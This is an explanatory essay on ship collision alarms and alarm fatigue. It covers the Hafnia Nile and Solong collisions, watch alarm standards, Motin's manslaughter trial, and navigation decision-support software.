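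The second mate returned at 6:01, saw the anchored tanker very close, switched to manual steering and put the rudder hard to starboard. A ship at 14 knots covers about 430 metres in a minute. At 6:02 the bow hit the *Ceres I*'s anchor chain, which caught on a fin along the *Hafnia Nile*'s hull and drew the ships together. The *Ceres I*'s bow then broke through the *Hafnia Nile*'s side near a fuel tank and a tank of naphtha, and both ships caught fire. Since the *Hafnia Nile* struck the chain before the hull, even a slightly earlier turn might have prevented the collision.

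The crew of the *Ceres I* could also have done more. They too judged the risk low at six miles. As the gap closed, they flashed a signal lamp and sounded the horn, but they never called the *Hafnia Nile* by radio. Their safety manual did not clearly explain how an anchored ship should contact one that was getting too close. A radio call would at least have sounded in the wheelhouse, and the second mate might have heard it through the curtain.

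### How an officer sets the alarm

The *Hafnia Nile* had two radars, which is usual for a ship of its size. An X-band radar gives a sharper picture, and an S-band radar works better in rain and rough seas. On each radar, the officer sets the limits for closest point of approach (CPA) and time to it (TCPA) that trigger the collision alarm, such as one mile and 12 minutes. Pressing a button acknowledges the alarm and stops the sound, but the other ship stays marked on the screen.

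The alarm needs both limits. With only a CPA limit, it would sound for a ship on a collision course two hours away, and with only a TCPA limit, it would sound for every ship about to draw level, even one passing ten miles off. Widening the CPA limit makes the alarm sound for more ships, and lengthening the TCPA limit makes it sound earlier.

With a TCPA limit of 12 minutes, an alarm for the *Ceres I* could have sounded at about 5:50, when the ships were 2.8 miles apart, leaving plenty of time to turn. But the alarm also depended on the CPA limit. If the *Hafnia Nile* was due to pass at 0.7 miles and the limit was half a mile, the alarm would not have sounded until the ship's course changed. From two miles away, a change of about 20 degrees turns a pass at 0.7 miles into a collision. Prosecutors allege that the lookout steered without orders. If he did, an alarm at that moment would have alerted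 the second mate to the danger.

If 0.7 miles was instead the width of the whole gap, any path through it would have come within 0.35 miles of one of the ships. An alarm set to half a mile would then have sounded even if all had gone to plan, and an officer expecting to pass close might have acknowledged it and carried on.

Silencing an alarm is less drastic than deactivating it, because a silenced alarm can still mark the dangerous ship on the screen. That mark is enough for an officer who is watching the radar, but an officer behind a curtain can't see it and needs the sound.

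### Why open-sea limits fail in dense traffic

In the open sea, a wide CPA limit costs the officer little because few ships come near. In a busy strait, the same limit takes in ships that are passing at a perfectly normal distance. A simple model shows how quickly these nuisance alarms build up. Suppose other ships are scattered at random and hold their course and speed. If C is the CPA limit in miles, w the typical speed of the other ships relative to one's own in knots, and ρ the number of ships per square mile, then

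new alarms per hour = 2 × C × w × ρ.

This is the number of ships in a strip of sea 2C miles wide and w miles long, which is the area that the officer's ship sweeps through in an hour relative to the others. If T is the TCPA limit in hours, the average number of ships inside both limits at any moment is the hourly rate multiplied by T, and the probability that there is at least one is

1 − e^(−2CwρT).

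The table uses a relative speed of 20 knots and a TCPA limit of 15 minutes, with invented traffic densities.

| Traffic | CPA limit | New alarms | Share of time with a ship inside both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ship per 500 square miles | 2 miles | One every 6 hours | 4% |
| One ship per 10 square miles | 2 miles | 8 an hour | 86% |
| One ship per 10 square miles | 0.5 miles | 2 an hour | 39% |

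With the two-mile limit, an officer in dense traffic would hear a new alarm every seven or eight minutes, and if nobody acknowledged them, the sound would be almost continuous. The rate is lower in real traffic, which is less random than this estimate assumes, because ships in a lane mostly travel the same way at similar speeds. But course changes raise the rate, because each one changes all the CPAs, and a ship that has already triggered the alarm can do so again. Two radars with the same settings may also both sound for the same ship.

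Narrowing the limit to half a mile cuts the number of alarms to a quarter, but leaves less room for error in the CPA. The alarm also will not sound for a ship due to pass at 0.7 miles, even if a small change would turn that pass into a collision.

### What officers do with their alarms

For *Development of a Concept for Bridge Alert Management* (2009), Motz, Hockel and colleagues recorded every alarm by hand on the bridges of six ships: two ferries, three container ships and a cruise ship. They counted an average of 4.4 alarms an hour in the open sea, 11.8 near the coast and 16.2 in confined waters such as harbour approaches. Collision alarms made up 31% of the total. Another 20% came on because the equipment had lost track of a ship.

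The researchers had expected officers to adjust the limits to suit the traffic, but on three ships nobody changed them, and on the others officers rarely did. Five ships used a CPA limit of half a mile, with TCPA limits between 6 and 15 minutes. One ferry had both limits at zero for the whole voyage, which in practice switched the alarm off. Officers on almost all the ships sometimes turned off the sound instead of changing the limits, usually when entering or leaving port, and those on the ferry with the zero limits kept both radars silent throughout.

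If the 31% share held in confined waters, these officers were therefore hearing about five collision alarms an hour there, even though most had set a narrow limit. By the formula above, a two-mile limit would have produced about 20 an hour.

Many of the alarms were also useless. Most collision alarms relied on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their position, course and speed. On two of the ships, vessels in a harbour basin on the other side of land triggered alarms. AIS-based alarms can also miss real dangers. Lloyd's List reports that the *Ceres I*, which was suspected of carrying sanctioned Iranian oil, had shown signs of AIS manipulation around the time of the collision. Such manipulation would not have hidden such a large ship from radar.

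Most of the 13 mariners whom Motz and colleagues interviewed wanted to be able to switch off the alarm sound in some situations. Some wanted this for noisy alarms of little importance, and others for heavy traffic, when they were already watching the instruments closely and expected alarms. The second reason is sensible, but only while somebody is watching the instruments.

### One alarm a minute

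The International Maritime Organization (IMO) tried to bring order to bridge alerts with a general standard. Its *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010) sorts alerts into four priorities and recommends that governments apply the standard to equipment installed from July 2014.

| Priority | When it applies | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to life or to the ship, so the crew must act at once | Set by a separate IMO code |
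| Alarm | The bridge team must attend and act immediately to avoid a hazard | Flashing light and a sound that lasts until someone acknowledges it or the condition ends |
| Warning | Not yet hazardous, but may become so | Flashing light and a brief sound |
| Caution | Needs more than ordinary attention | Steady light, no sound |

A warning that nobody acknowledges must repeat or become an alarm within five minutes. An officer can silence an alarm for only 30 seconds, after which the sound should start again unless they have acknowledged it. *Bridge alert management*, a British document on approving such equipment, adds that pressing the silence button repeatedly must not stop the sound from coming back.

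The standard also treats collision alarms differently from most others. It gathers all alerts on one central display, but a collision alarm should sound only at the radar, because an officer needs the radar picture to judge the danger. This makes the officer look at the right screen, but it also means that if someone turns off the sound at the radars, no other panel will sound the alarm.

Ships can meet this standard and still have a great many alarms. Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025), in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, observed the bridges of two cruise ships that complied with it. On a calm overnight trip between Minorca and Mallorca, they counted 352 alarms in just under 16 hours. They could not tell whether 50 of these came from the radar or the electronic chart, partly because the officers acknowledged them so quickly. On a night passage through the Strait of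 Gibraltar, they counted 163 in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about one a minute, mostly from the radars and electronic charts. The peak rate was 74 an hour, or more than 12 in ten minutes. An international standard for industrial control rooms recommends no more than 10 in ten minutes.

When the researchers asked the officers at Gibraltar how many alarms there had been, they guessed between 50 and 70. They had called it a quiet passage, with less traffic than usual, and had mostly navigated by looking out of the windows. This is probably the study's most telling result, because alarms are meant to get attention and well over half of these had left no impression on the officers. Two officers and two lookouts were on the bridge that night, while the *Hafnia Nile* had one man in the wheelhouse.

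The researchers deliberately chose companies with good safety records, so the rest of the industry is unlikely to be much better. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024) describes the wider project in full, which covered 65 watchkeepers on 15 ships. Its foreword attributes the problem to the unintended effect of combining many separate alarm requirements. Each requirement may have been reasonable when it was added, often after an accident, but the officer has to deal with their combined effect.

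### Bored and overloaded

In an annual report published on 17 July 2025, a year after the collision, Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB 2025) called for a radical rethink of the role of human watchkeepers. The chief inspector was writing about other collisions, including that of the cargo ships *Scot Carrier* and *Karin Høj*. IIMS's *UK MAIB Annual Report 2024 published* reproduces the argument that "humans do not make good monitors" and will find other things to do if under-stimulated. According to Nautilus Federation's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist*, the branch also said that people are often reluctant to use the functions that would alert them to a problem, and that it would look into this in future investigations.

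The first remark repeats Bainbridge's point about vigilance. The usual remedy is an alarm, and the second remark explains why it often fails. Officers' apparent reluctance may be a reasonable response to an alarm every minute. But officers who turn the sound off in a strait can easily forget to turn it back on in open water, where boredom is the bigger danger and alarms are few enough to be useful.

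Neither boredom nor overload fully explains the *Hafnia Nile* collision. The second mate had plenty to do, since he had changed course and speed several times for other ships before going to the chartroom. He was very tired and had two reports to write.

### Was it a safeguard?

On one reading, the crew removed a safeguard and the officer of the watch must answer for it. The bureau roughly agreed about the alarms, concluding that their absence removed an important chance to detect the danger earlier. The COLREGs require an officer to use all available means to judge the risk of collision. If there were too many alarms, he could have narrowed the limits that triggered them and kept the sound on. He also should not have left the wheelhouse in heavy traffic while the alarms were off.

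On the other reading, an alarm that people have to mute to do their work was never a safeguard. Evidence from other ships supports this quite strongly. Officers on ships with good safety records get far more alarms than they can take in, and in a strait nearly all of them concern ships that will pass safely. Because real hazards are rare, most warnings from even a sensitive alarm will be unnecessary, as with false warnings in cars. The second mate also may not have silenced the alarm himself. He had been aboard for only about 18 hours and could have inherited the settings, although checking them was part of taking over the watch. The master had been on the bridge earlier that night and could have checked them too.

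The second reading explains why the alarms were off, but it does not excuse leaving the radar unattended. Muting the sound is defensible while an officer is watching the screen and looking out of the window, but it becomes dangerous when the officer walks away. Even an imperfect alarm would have been more useful than usual that morning, because the second mate was behind a curtain and had no other source of information. Unnecessary alarms would have helped too, by interrupting his paperwork.

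An alarm that officers could tolerate leaving on would be better. Motz and colleagues describe one proposal, in which the equipment adjusts its alarm limits to the type of encounter, the sea area, the visibility and how well the ships can manoeuvre. A first test on recorded traffic significantly reduced the number of warnings. But that traffic was in the open sea, where the problem is smallest, and fewer warnings are an improvement only if the equipment still warns officers about the dangerous ships.

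### Two men charged

On 2 July 2025, Singapore's Maritime and Port Authority charged the second mate and the able seafarer serving as lookout under the Merchant Shipping Act. The Maritime Executive's *Singapore Charges Two from Hafnia Nile with Causing Fatal Tanker Collision* (2025) reports that the second mate is accused of failing to make a full appraisal of the risks and failing to ensure a proper watch, and the lookout of failing to keep a proper lookout, steering without orders, and failing to tell the officer after seeing that the ship was "approaching close" to the *Ceres I*. Each faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to S$50,000 (about US$39,000), or both, according to NDTV's *Indian National Charged In Singapore Over Ship Collision That Killed 1*. Both cases were still open when The Maritime Executive described the bureau's findings in January 2026, and no verdict or sentence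 appears to have been reported since.

The reported charges concern how the two men kept watch and do not mention the radar alarms. If the allegation against the lookout is true, he knew that the ships were getting close but did not tell the officer. That limits what an alarm could have added, but one would have alerted the officer without depending on a junior crew member to interrupt his superior's work.

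A recent case under the same Act suggests what penalties a conviction might bring. In June 2024 the Dutch dredger *Vox Maxima* hit a stationary ship in Singapore and caused a large oil spill. The master and the officer in charge of the watch pleaded guilty to failing to discharge their duties properly, and a court fined each of them S$20,000, according to Stomp's *Dutch dredger crew fined over worst oil spill in S'pore*. Two engineers had to pay twice as much, according to The Star's *Fines for four men from Dutch dredging boat* (2025). The penalties could be heavier in the *Hafnia Nile* case because the collision killed someone.

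The charges don't cover the decisions that put an exhausted man on watch. In Elish's terms, the officer and the lookout may be absorbing blame for a staffing arrangement that others made, though the second mate had many minutes to prevent the collision, unlike Vasquez in the last 1.2 seconds at Tempe. Hafnia, the operating company, now requires watchkeepers to rest in a hotel before joining a ship and bars them from doing administrative work on the bridge unless someone is keeping a proper lookout. It also reinforced its rules on how many people must be on the bridge and carried out surprise bridge audits during 2025.

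The hotel rule is probably the most valuable of these, because an officer cannot make up for lost sleep by being conscientious. The bureau also recommended keeping radar alarms active. That will be hard to enforce in dense traffic unless crews learn to set alarm limits that suit it, since the officers on Motz's six ships could adjust the alarm but mostly turned off the sound.

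## The container ship Solong, 2025: the watch alarm switched off

Less than eight months after the *Hafnia Nile* collision, another ship ran into an anchored tanker. On 10 March 2025 the container ship *Solong* was sailing from Grangemouth in Scotland to Rotterdam, on autopilot at about 16 knots. Its master, Vladimir Motin, was alone on watch. At 9:47 a.m. UK time the ship hit the side of the *Stena Immaculate*, an American tanker anchored off the Humber estuary with about 220,000 barrels of jet fuel aboard. The fuel caught fire. Mark Pernia, a 38-year-old able seaman working at the *Solong*'s bow, died, and the other 36 people on the two ships escaped.

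Motin had switched off the watch alarm, which sounds unless someone on the bridge regularly shows that they are present and awake. At his trial for manslaughter, he said he had seen the tanker and tried to turn away, but had pressed the wrong button and left the ship on autopilot.

### Thirty-six minutes

Apart from one slight deviation, the *Solong* had held the same course for more than eight hours, according to MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2025). Motin took over the watch at 7 a.m. after about eight hours off duty, which gave him a much better chance to rest than the second mate of the *Hafnia Nile* had.

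The Independent's *Ship captain jailed over fatal crash off Yorkshire coast* reports that the tanker was visible on the *Solong*'s radar for 36 minutes before the collision. At 15.2 knots, the *Solong*'s speed at impact, a ship covers 9.1 nautical miles (17 km) in that time. Witnesses told the court that the radar display had a range setting of nine miles, so the tanker probably appeared almost as soon as it was in range.

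Most of the times and distances below come from the trial judge's description of Motin's own version of events in *R v Vladimir Motin* (Mr Justice Baker, 2026). The last column gives the angle the Solong needed to turn to pass one mile from the tanker, the Nautical Institute's rule of thumb for restricted waters. If a ship turns instantly, the distance at which it passes a stationary ship dead ahead is the current distance multiplied by the sine of the angle of turn.

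| Distance to the tanker | Time left | Stage of the approach | Turn needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 9 miles | 36 minutes | Tanker appears on the radar | 6° |
| 8 miles | 30 minutes | Motin recognises the risk, by his account | 7° |
| 3 miles | About 12 minutes | Motin watches the tanker by eye, by his account | 19° |
| 1 mile | Just under 4 minutes | Motin tries to turn, by his account | Too late |
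| 0.5 miles | Just under 2 minutes | Motin believes he has no steering, by his account | Too late |

At one mile the safety margin had gone, but Motin could still have avoided hitting the tanker, which was 183 metres long. A 20-degree turn there would have taken the *Solong* about 630 metres clear of the point it was heading for, or somewhat less because a ship takes time to start turning. Baker thought turning at one mile was not necessarily unsafe, but left little room to recover if anything went wrong.

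It is less clear how early Motin could have seen the tanker by eye. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecuted him, says he could have seen it 12 minutes before the collision, but MAIB reported that visibility in the area was patchy, ranging from a quarter of a mile to two miles. Two miles would have given him seven and a half minutes, and a quarter of a mile less than one. Motin told the court that visibility never fell below two miles. Fog would not have helped his defence, because the radar would still have shown the tanker and the need for a lookout would have been greater. According to The Maritime Executive's *Solong Captain Denies Falling Asleep Before Hitting Stena Immaculate* (2026), he gave the visibility as his reason for letting Pernia, who had lookout duty that morning, help the chief engineer with repairs instead. The ship had a crew of 14, five more than its required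 minimum.

MAIB noted that the *Stena Immaculate* had no dedicated lookout on its bridge either. According to gCaptain, the ship's manager, Crowley, replied that the second officer was on watch and that the requirements differ for a ship at anchor. An anchored ship cannot easily move away, but its crew can try to alert the crew of an approaching ship.

### How the watch alarm works

A watch alarm responds to the officer's inactivity, unlike a radar collision alarm, which responds to traffic. IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) sets a dormant period of 3 to 12 minutes. If the officer does not reset the system before that period ends, the signals start.

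| Time since the dormant period ended | Signal |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A light flashes on the bridge |
| 15 seconds | An alarm also sounds on the bridge |
| 30 seconds | An alarm sounds where the back-up officer, the master or both are |
| 2 minutes | An alarm sounds for other crew members who could take action |

Cargo ships may combine the last two stages. Larger ships may wait up to three minutes between the two stages to give the back-up officer or master time to reach the bridge. The remote alarms must be loud enough to wake people.

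Pressing a reset button once cancels all the signals and starts a new dormant period. The buttons must be in places that allow a proper lookout. Holding one down does not postpone the alarm, so an officer cannot defeat the system by jamming a button. Using other bridge equipment, such as the radar, can also reset the system if the installation allows it.

The Maritime Executive's reports of the trial give the alarm's dormant period as 30 minutes, but the standard's maximum is 12. Suppose an officer collapses just after pressing the button, a colleague needs two minutes to reach the bridge, and the colleague must turn the ship by the time it is one mile from the hazard. At the *Solong*'s speed and with a 12-minute dormant period, the colleague would arrive in time only if the officer had collapsed at least 18 minutes before the projected collision. A 3-minute period would require about 9 minutes,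 and a 30-minute period would require 36, the whole time the tanker was on the radar.

The system can run constantly, come on automatically with the autopilot, or stay off. Under the standard, only the master may choose among these settings or change the dormant period, and the rest of the crew must be unable to tamper with the equipment. This works well when a master wants to keep a tired junior officer awake. On the *Solong*, the master was also the officer of the watch, so the alarm would have monitored the only person allowed to switch it off.

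The court heard that the alarm may have been off for months. Prosecutors did not establish why. The standard requires the equipment to show its current setting to whoever is on watch, so the *Solong*'s other officers could presumably see that the alarm was off. Only the master had the authority to turn it back on. In his sentencing remarks, Baker said Motin was knowingly flouting the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) by routinely sailing with the alarm off.

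### Present, awake and not looking

Motin told the court that the lack of an alarm had nothing to do with the collision. Baker did not find that an alarm would have prevented it, and thought that suggestion speculative.

The IMO says that the watch alarm monitors the officer's awareness, but a button press shows only that someone is on the bridge and awake enough to press it. That person may not have looked at the radar or understood it. The alarm is cruder than Ford's camera, which at least checks the driver's eyes.

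If Motin had fallen asleep, the alarm would probably have woken him or brought another officer to the bridge. He denied sleeping or leaving his post, and both sides at the trial accepted that he was on the bridge. The chief engineer and the cook spent 20 to 30 minutes there with him during the period when Baker thought he was not keeping a proper lookout. If he was awake and talking, he could have pressed the button each time the light flashed and still not kept a proper lookout.

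Even so, the alarm might have helped a little. With the alarm set to its longest permitted interval, Motin would have had to go to a position with a proper view at least once every 12 minutes or so. If the CPS is right about the visibility, one of those visits would probably have given him a chance to notice the tanker. However, the San Antonio driver had three such chances in his last five seconds and used none of them.

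### The wrong button

Motin said he pressed a button about a mile from the tanker to switch from autopilot to manual steering, and then tried to turn. He said the ship did not respond, even when he tried to order 40 degrees of rudder. If he had pressed the wrong button, the autopilot was still steering while he believed he was. In this kind of control-allocation failure, often called mode confusion, the person and the machine both work normally, but the person is wrong about which of them has control.

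Cars that meet UN Regulation 157 reduce this risk by letting the driver take over with a firm turn of the wheel. On the *Solong*, the officer first had to select manual steering with the lower of two buttons. The upper one selected autopilot. Pressing it when the autopilot was already on would presumably have changed nothing, and to tell that it was still on, the officer would have had to notice which button was lit or check a tiny green light on the autopilot's heading control.

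Motin said that the stickers on these buttons had confused him. Captain Vaduva, who alternated with him as master, had added them in December 2023 because the original labels had worn away. A robot's head marked the autopilot and a ship's wheel marked manual steering. Motin said he had taken the robot for a smiley face, which he thought meant manual steering. Baker called this a lie. He found that Vaduva had explained the stickers to Motin in April 2024, and that Motin had since sailed with them for about six months without difficulty.

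Motin also said that he suspected a mechanical fault. *Solong's Captain Defends Actions, Suggests Steering Problems* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that a company representative had told him a few days earlier about a sister ship, the *Samskip Express*, whose rudder had suddenly jammed without setting off an alarm. Motin said he tried the suggested remedy, which was to stop and restart the steering gear, and remained convinced that he had the same fault even when this did not work. Experts who gave evidence at the trial found no fault in the *Solong*'s equipment.

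The wrong button is the most believable part of Motin's story. People do make slips with familiar controls, particularly under pressure. Baker accepted this but thought it implausible that Motin had made such an error. None of the trial's experts specialised in human behaviour, and Baker may have been a little too confident on this point. But pressing the wrong button would explain at most the two minutes between one mile and half a mile. It would not explain why an experienced master who had recognised the risk at eight miles waited until one mile to act, or why he then did nothing else.

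Even without steering, Motin could have made a crash stop, an emergency stop using the engine that required only the throttle lever. Half a nautical mile is 926 metres, and in one police interview he had said that a crash stop took 600. It would also have swung the ship about 20 degrees to starboard, so any collision with the tanker would have been slow and at an angle. Motin told the court that it was too late and that he was afraid of hitting the tanker's accommodation block. He could also have warned both crews.

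### Who had the helm of the *John S. McCain*

Confusion over steering contributed to a collision in the Singapore Strait on 21 August 2017. The American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* when the destroyer's crew believed they had lost steering. The destroyer turned into the tanker's path. Ten of its sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

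The crew had been moving control of the engines from the helm to a neighbouring console, the lee helm. At 5:20:39 a.m. they accidentally transferred the steering as well, according to Professional Mariner. The helmsman could no longer steer, but the lee helm could control the rudders. The throttles for the two sides of the ship were also no longer linked, and uneven thrust helped turn the destroyer to port. When sailors at a steering station near the stern took control about three minutes later, they briefly steered further to port. Nobody pressed the override button on the bridge. The ships collided at 5:24, so the crew had a little over three minutes to work out what had happened, slightly less than Motin had at one mile.

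The design made this mistake easier. In the steering system's normal mode, two people had to act before control could pass from one console to another. Crews on the *John S. McCain* and similar ships often used a backup mode without this safeguard, The Maritime Executive reports. In findings reprinted by PassageMaker, the NTSB also said that the touch-screen controls made such errors more likely and that the written procedures did not explain how to transfer control. It attributed the collision mainly to the US Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The crew also contributed by losing situation awareness and failing to follow the emergency procedure, which required them to warn nearby ships.

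The NTSB criticized the Navy, but the destroyer's commander, Alfredo Sanchez, had already pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018. In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would replace the touch screens on its destroyers with mechanical controls.

The *John S. McCain* collision makes it easier to believe that trained sailors can lose track of who is steering, but it gives Motin's account only limited support. Investigators of that collision could establish when steering control moved and how the confusion led to the turn. In Motin's case, the evidence that he pressed the wrong button came mainly from him, and he did not mention a steering problem to his crew after they abandoned ship.

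### Fault and gross negligence

Motin stood trial at the Old Bailey in London for gross negligence manslaughter. CPS's *North Sea boat crash captain convicted over ‘exceptionally bad’ negligence* (2026) lists what the prosecution had to prove: that he owed Pernia a duty of care and breached it, that the breach carried a serious and obvious risk of death, that it caused or significantly contributed to Pernia's death, and that the negligence was "truly, exceptionally bad". An ordinary mistake does not meet the last requirement, even if it is fatal.

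According to MarineLink, Motin's lawyer, James Leonard, accepted that his client had a duty to avoid the collision and was at fault for failing to do so. Leonard asked the jury to consider whether Motin's fault had caused the collision and whether it was gross negligence or "something less than that".

Faure Walker (2026), one of the prosecution's barristers, records that the prosecution relied on expert evidence and on breaches of the COLREGs. The ship's data recorder showed no change of course or speed before impact. LBC reports that the prosecutor said in the closing speech that the only thing not working that day was "the man in the dock". The CPS says that Motin ignored working radar alerts. Those alerts may have been visual, at least near the end, because the bridge recording played to the jury contained a long silence before the collision.

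The jury unanimously found Motin guilty on 2 February 2026, after deliberating for eight hours. In his title, Broomhall calls the conviction *A landmark moment for maritime criminal accountability*. The case was unusually clear because Motin had more than half an hour to make a small change of course, whereas Rafaela Vasquez had only a few seconds to respond.

### The defence that was worse than the finding

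The verdict did not settle what Motin had been doing on the bridge, so Baker had to decide that before sentencing him. Either Motin had failed to notice the tanker, or he had known about it and carried on at full speed without warning anyone. Motin's own account was the second. Baker thought that this would be worse and would justify a longer sentence, because it would mean that Motin had been reckless about the lives of both crews.

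Baker doubted Motin's account and thought it more likely that he had stopped keeping a proper lookout about 47 minutes before the collision and did not notice the tanker until the impact or an instant before it. For a full minute after the impact, Motin did nothing except pull back the throttle when he heard the engine overload. His first description to the chief engineer suggested that he had seen the tanker only at the last moment. Sailors on the *Stena Immaculate* had also thought at the time that there might be nobody on the *Solong*'s bridge.

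Messages from Motin's wife are weaker evidence. Baker inferred from them that Motin had told her he had not seen the tanker. But the CPS says she told him to think of an alibi and advised him to say he had not seen the tanker on his equipment, so the idea could have been hers. Baker's conclusion does not depend on these messages, and he did not regard any one piece of evidence as proof.

This finding also changes how one should judge Motin's failure to sound the alarm. Baker said that sounding it would surely have saved Pernia, who could have left the bow. But if Motin had not noticed the tanker, he had no reason to warn anyone, and his failure to turn, stop or give a warning followed from his earlier failure to look.

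On 5 February Baker sentenced Motin to six years in prison. He placed the offence at the top of the sentencing guideline's three-to-seven-year range for medium culpability, partly because of the damage to both ships and the danger to their crews. He then took a year off for Motin's good record, late signs of remorse and likely isolation as a Russian in a British prison. Baker gave him less credit for his record because the watch alarm had been switched off, and called him "a serious accident waiting to happen". Motin must serve four years before he is eligible for release on licence. In his published remarks, Baker said the case fell just short of "blatant disregard" for a very high risk of death, although The Independent reported that he had found such disregard.

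Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone does not fit Motin well. He commanded the ship, had plenty of time to act, and had chosen to go without a lookout or the watch alarm. His conviction does not explain why nobody in the company corrected these practices. Motin said he had often kept watch alone and was "absolutely" comfortable doing so. If the alarm had been off for months, it was also off when other officers stood watch at night.

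MAIB's investigation covers watchkeeping on both ships, crewing, fatigue and the use of the area as an anchorage. It was still open when MAIB updated its list of current investigations in December 2025, and no final report appears to have followed. MAIB does not apportion blame, and courts cannot use its reports to do so.

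## Ships that plan their own avoidance: software trials and the IMO code

The *Solong*'s autopilot held a course, and the ship's radar could show how close another ship would pass, but Motin had to work out any turn. Many radars have a trial-manoeuvre function, which predicts the result of a turn the officer is considering. Newer software proposes a turn, and some programs also carry it out. A tired or distracted officer then gets a proposed turn along with the alarm, but has to judge within minutes whether it is right.

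Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A ship collision avoidance system for human-machine cooperation during collision avoidance*, found that researchers had mostly worked on two separate kinds of system. Systems for crewed ships detect a danger but leave the officer to find a way out, while systems for uncrewed ships find a way out but don't let people understand or change it. An operator who disagrees with an uncrewed ship's system must switch to manual control, analyse the encounter from the beginning and find another solution alone, while the ships keep getting closer. Huang and colleagues designed a system that would spare the operator from starting over.

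### Testing every course and speed

Their method uses the velocity obstacle, which is the set of courses and speeds that would lead to a collision. In the earlier example, two crossing ships, one heading north and the other west at 15 knots, will meet in 24 minutes. Software on the first ship can calculate the closest point of approach (CPA) for every course and speed available to it, assuming the other ship holds its course and speed. If the ships must stay a mile apart and the first keeps its speed, the velocity obstacle covers every course within about 14 degrees of north. The first ship can avoid the other by turning slightly further than that to either side.

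The basic method treats a ship as if it could change its velocity instantly. A real ship has a propeller and a rudder but no direct control over its sideways motion, so it slides outwards as it turns. Huang and colleagues therefore predict the track the ship would follow after each possible order, and mark the order as dangerous if that track would ever bring the ship too close to the other ship.

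They chose this method because it maps all the dangerous manoeuvres, so the operator can pick a safe alternative to the suggested turn or check an idea of their own. An operator shown only one suggested turn can only accept it or switch to manual. Of the 14 kinds of algorithm they compared, only the velocity obstacle could provide everything they wanted to display.

### Acting unless the operator objects

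The operator sees a chart with changes of heading along one axis and changes of speed along the other. Dangerous combinations are red, safe ones are blank, and an asterisk marks the manoeuvre the software rates best. The operator can choose another point in the blank area, and an alarm goes off if they choose a red point. If the operator does nothing, the ship carries out the manoeuvre at the asterisk.

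The software picks that manoeuvre in three steps. If the route's planned course and speed are safe, it chooses them. Otherwise, if the ship's present course and speed are safe, it keeps those. If neither option is safe, it looks for the smallest safe change, weighting changes of speed 81 times as heavily as changes of heading because navigators usually prefer to turn.

Huang and colleagues tested the system in computer simulations. In one, an 88-metre ship heading north at 10 knots had to give way under the COLREGs to another ship heading south-west at the same speed. The researchers set a safety distance of 0.2 miles, or about four ship lengths, which is a fifth of what the Nautical Institute suggests for restricted waters. They tried three versions of the first ship's controls, and that ship avoided the other each time.

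But the software ranked a turn to port as the best manoeuvre. In this encounter, a port turn takes the ship across the other's bow, and Rule 15 of the COLREGs requires a ship that is giving way to avoid crossing ahead if circumstances allow. By design, the software does not apply the rules in automatic mode. Huang and colleagues leave them to the operator because they consider people better at interpreting regulations and computers better at calculating.

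That division of labour is sensible while the operator is paying attention, but the software treats silence as approval, even if the operator has fallen asleep. The ship would then make a turn that nobody had checked against the rules, and the officer of the other ship, expecting it to follow them, might turn the same way. Requiring approval for every manoeuvre would not solve this, because a ship with a sleeping operator would then hold its course even towards a collision. A safer default would be a manoeuvre that follows the rules in ordinary encounters, with the operator handling the exceptions.

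### Nineteen navigators and a "co-pilot"

Wärtsilä, a Finnish maritime technology company, took a more cautious approach with its Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring system, which only gives advice. It displays a proposed change of course or speed, and a "play ahead" function shows how the traffic would develop if the officer followed the proposal. Aylward, Weber and colleagues tested the system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden for their 2022 paper, *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*.

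The 19 participants included seven final-year students, four instructors, three serving officers and two pilots. They worked in groups, with one person alone on each of three simulated bridges, and their simulated ships met in three traffic situations of about 25 minutes each. Every participant navigated both with and without the system, but never in the same situation twice. The researchers interviewed each group afterwards.

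The system was set to make suggestions when another ship would pass within half a mile in the next 20 to 24 minutes. That is much earlier than the collision alarms on the ships that Motz and colleagues studied. An early suggestion gives the officer time to think, but it depends on the other ship holding its course for 20 minutes or more, during which a ship at 15 knots covers at least five miles. Under the simple traffic model used for the *Hafnia Nile*, with one ship per 10 square miles, at least one ship would be inside those limits about half the time, so a suggestion would often be on the screen.

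Most participants liked the system, and one said it felt like having a co-pilot. They valued the "play ahead" function most because it let them see the consequences of a turn before making it. They also called the system blunt because it considered their own ship's problem without accounting for how a turn would affect other ships. All of them thought it lacked seamanship, and some worried that less careful navigators would stop thinking for themselves.

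Participants' trust depended heavily on when the system disagreed with them. If its first suggestions conflicted with their own plans, they usually dismissed the system and sometimes called it dangerous. If the first suggestions matched, they tolerated later conflicts more easily. Judging advice this way is understandable but unreliable, because a system that is right in the easy early stage of an encounter could earn trust that it does not deserve in the difficult stage. Ford's and Tesla's systems earned undeserved trust in the same way on straight, empty roads.

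The trial shows that navigators can use such a system and want some of what it offers, but not that the system prevents collisions. The findings come from interviews, not from comparing how close the ships passed. The simulated weather was perfect, with no wind or current, and no participant started with a negative view of this kind of help. There are few other trials to compare it with. Aylward and colleagues mention two earlier advisory systems, NAVDEC and MARPA, that gave promising results but had seen little development since.

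### Showing the reasoning

Several participants called the Wärtsilä system a "black box" and wanted to know why it had made each suggestion. Researchers use the term "transparency" for how much of its reasoning a system shows. Van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) reviewed experiments on transparency in a range of automated systems. According to Aylward and colleagues' summary of the review, showing operators more of the reasoning behind a machine's proposed action appears to improve their performance and awareness of the situation, and to have a positive effect on mental workload.

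The benefit for workload is a little surprising, because more information takes longer to read. A likely explanation is that an operator who gets only a suggestion has to work out the reasons for it, which takes more effort than reading them. But the Chalmers participants also feared information overload, and at some point more information must overload officers, especially on a bridge where they already acknowledge an alarm a minute without remembering most of them.

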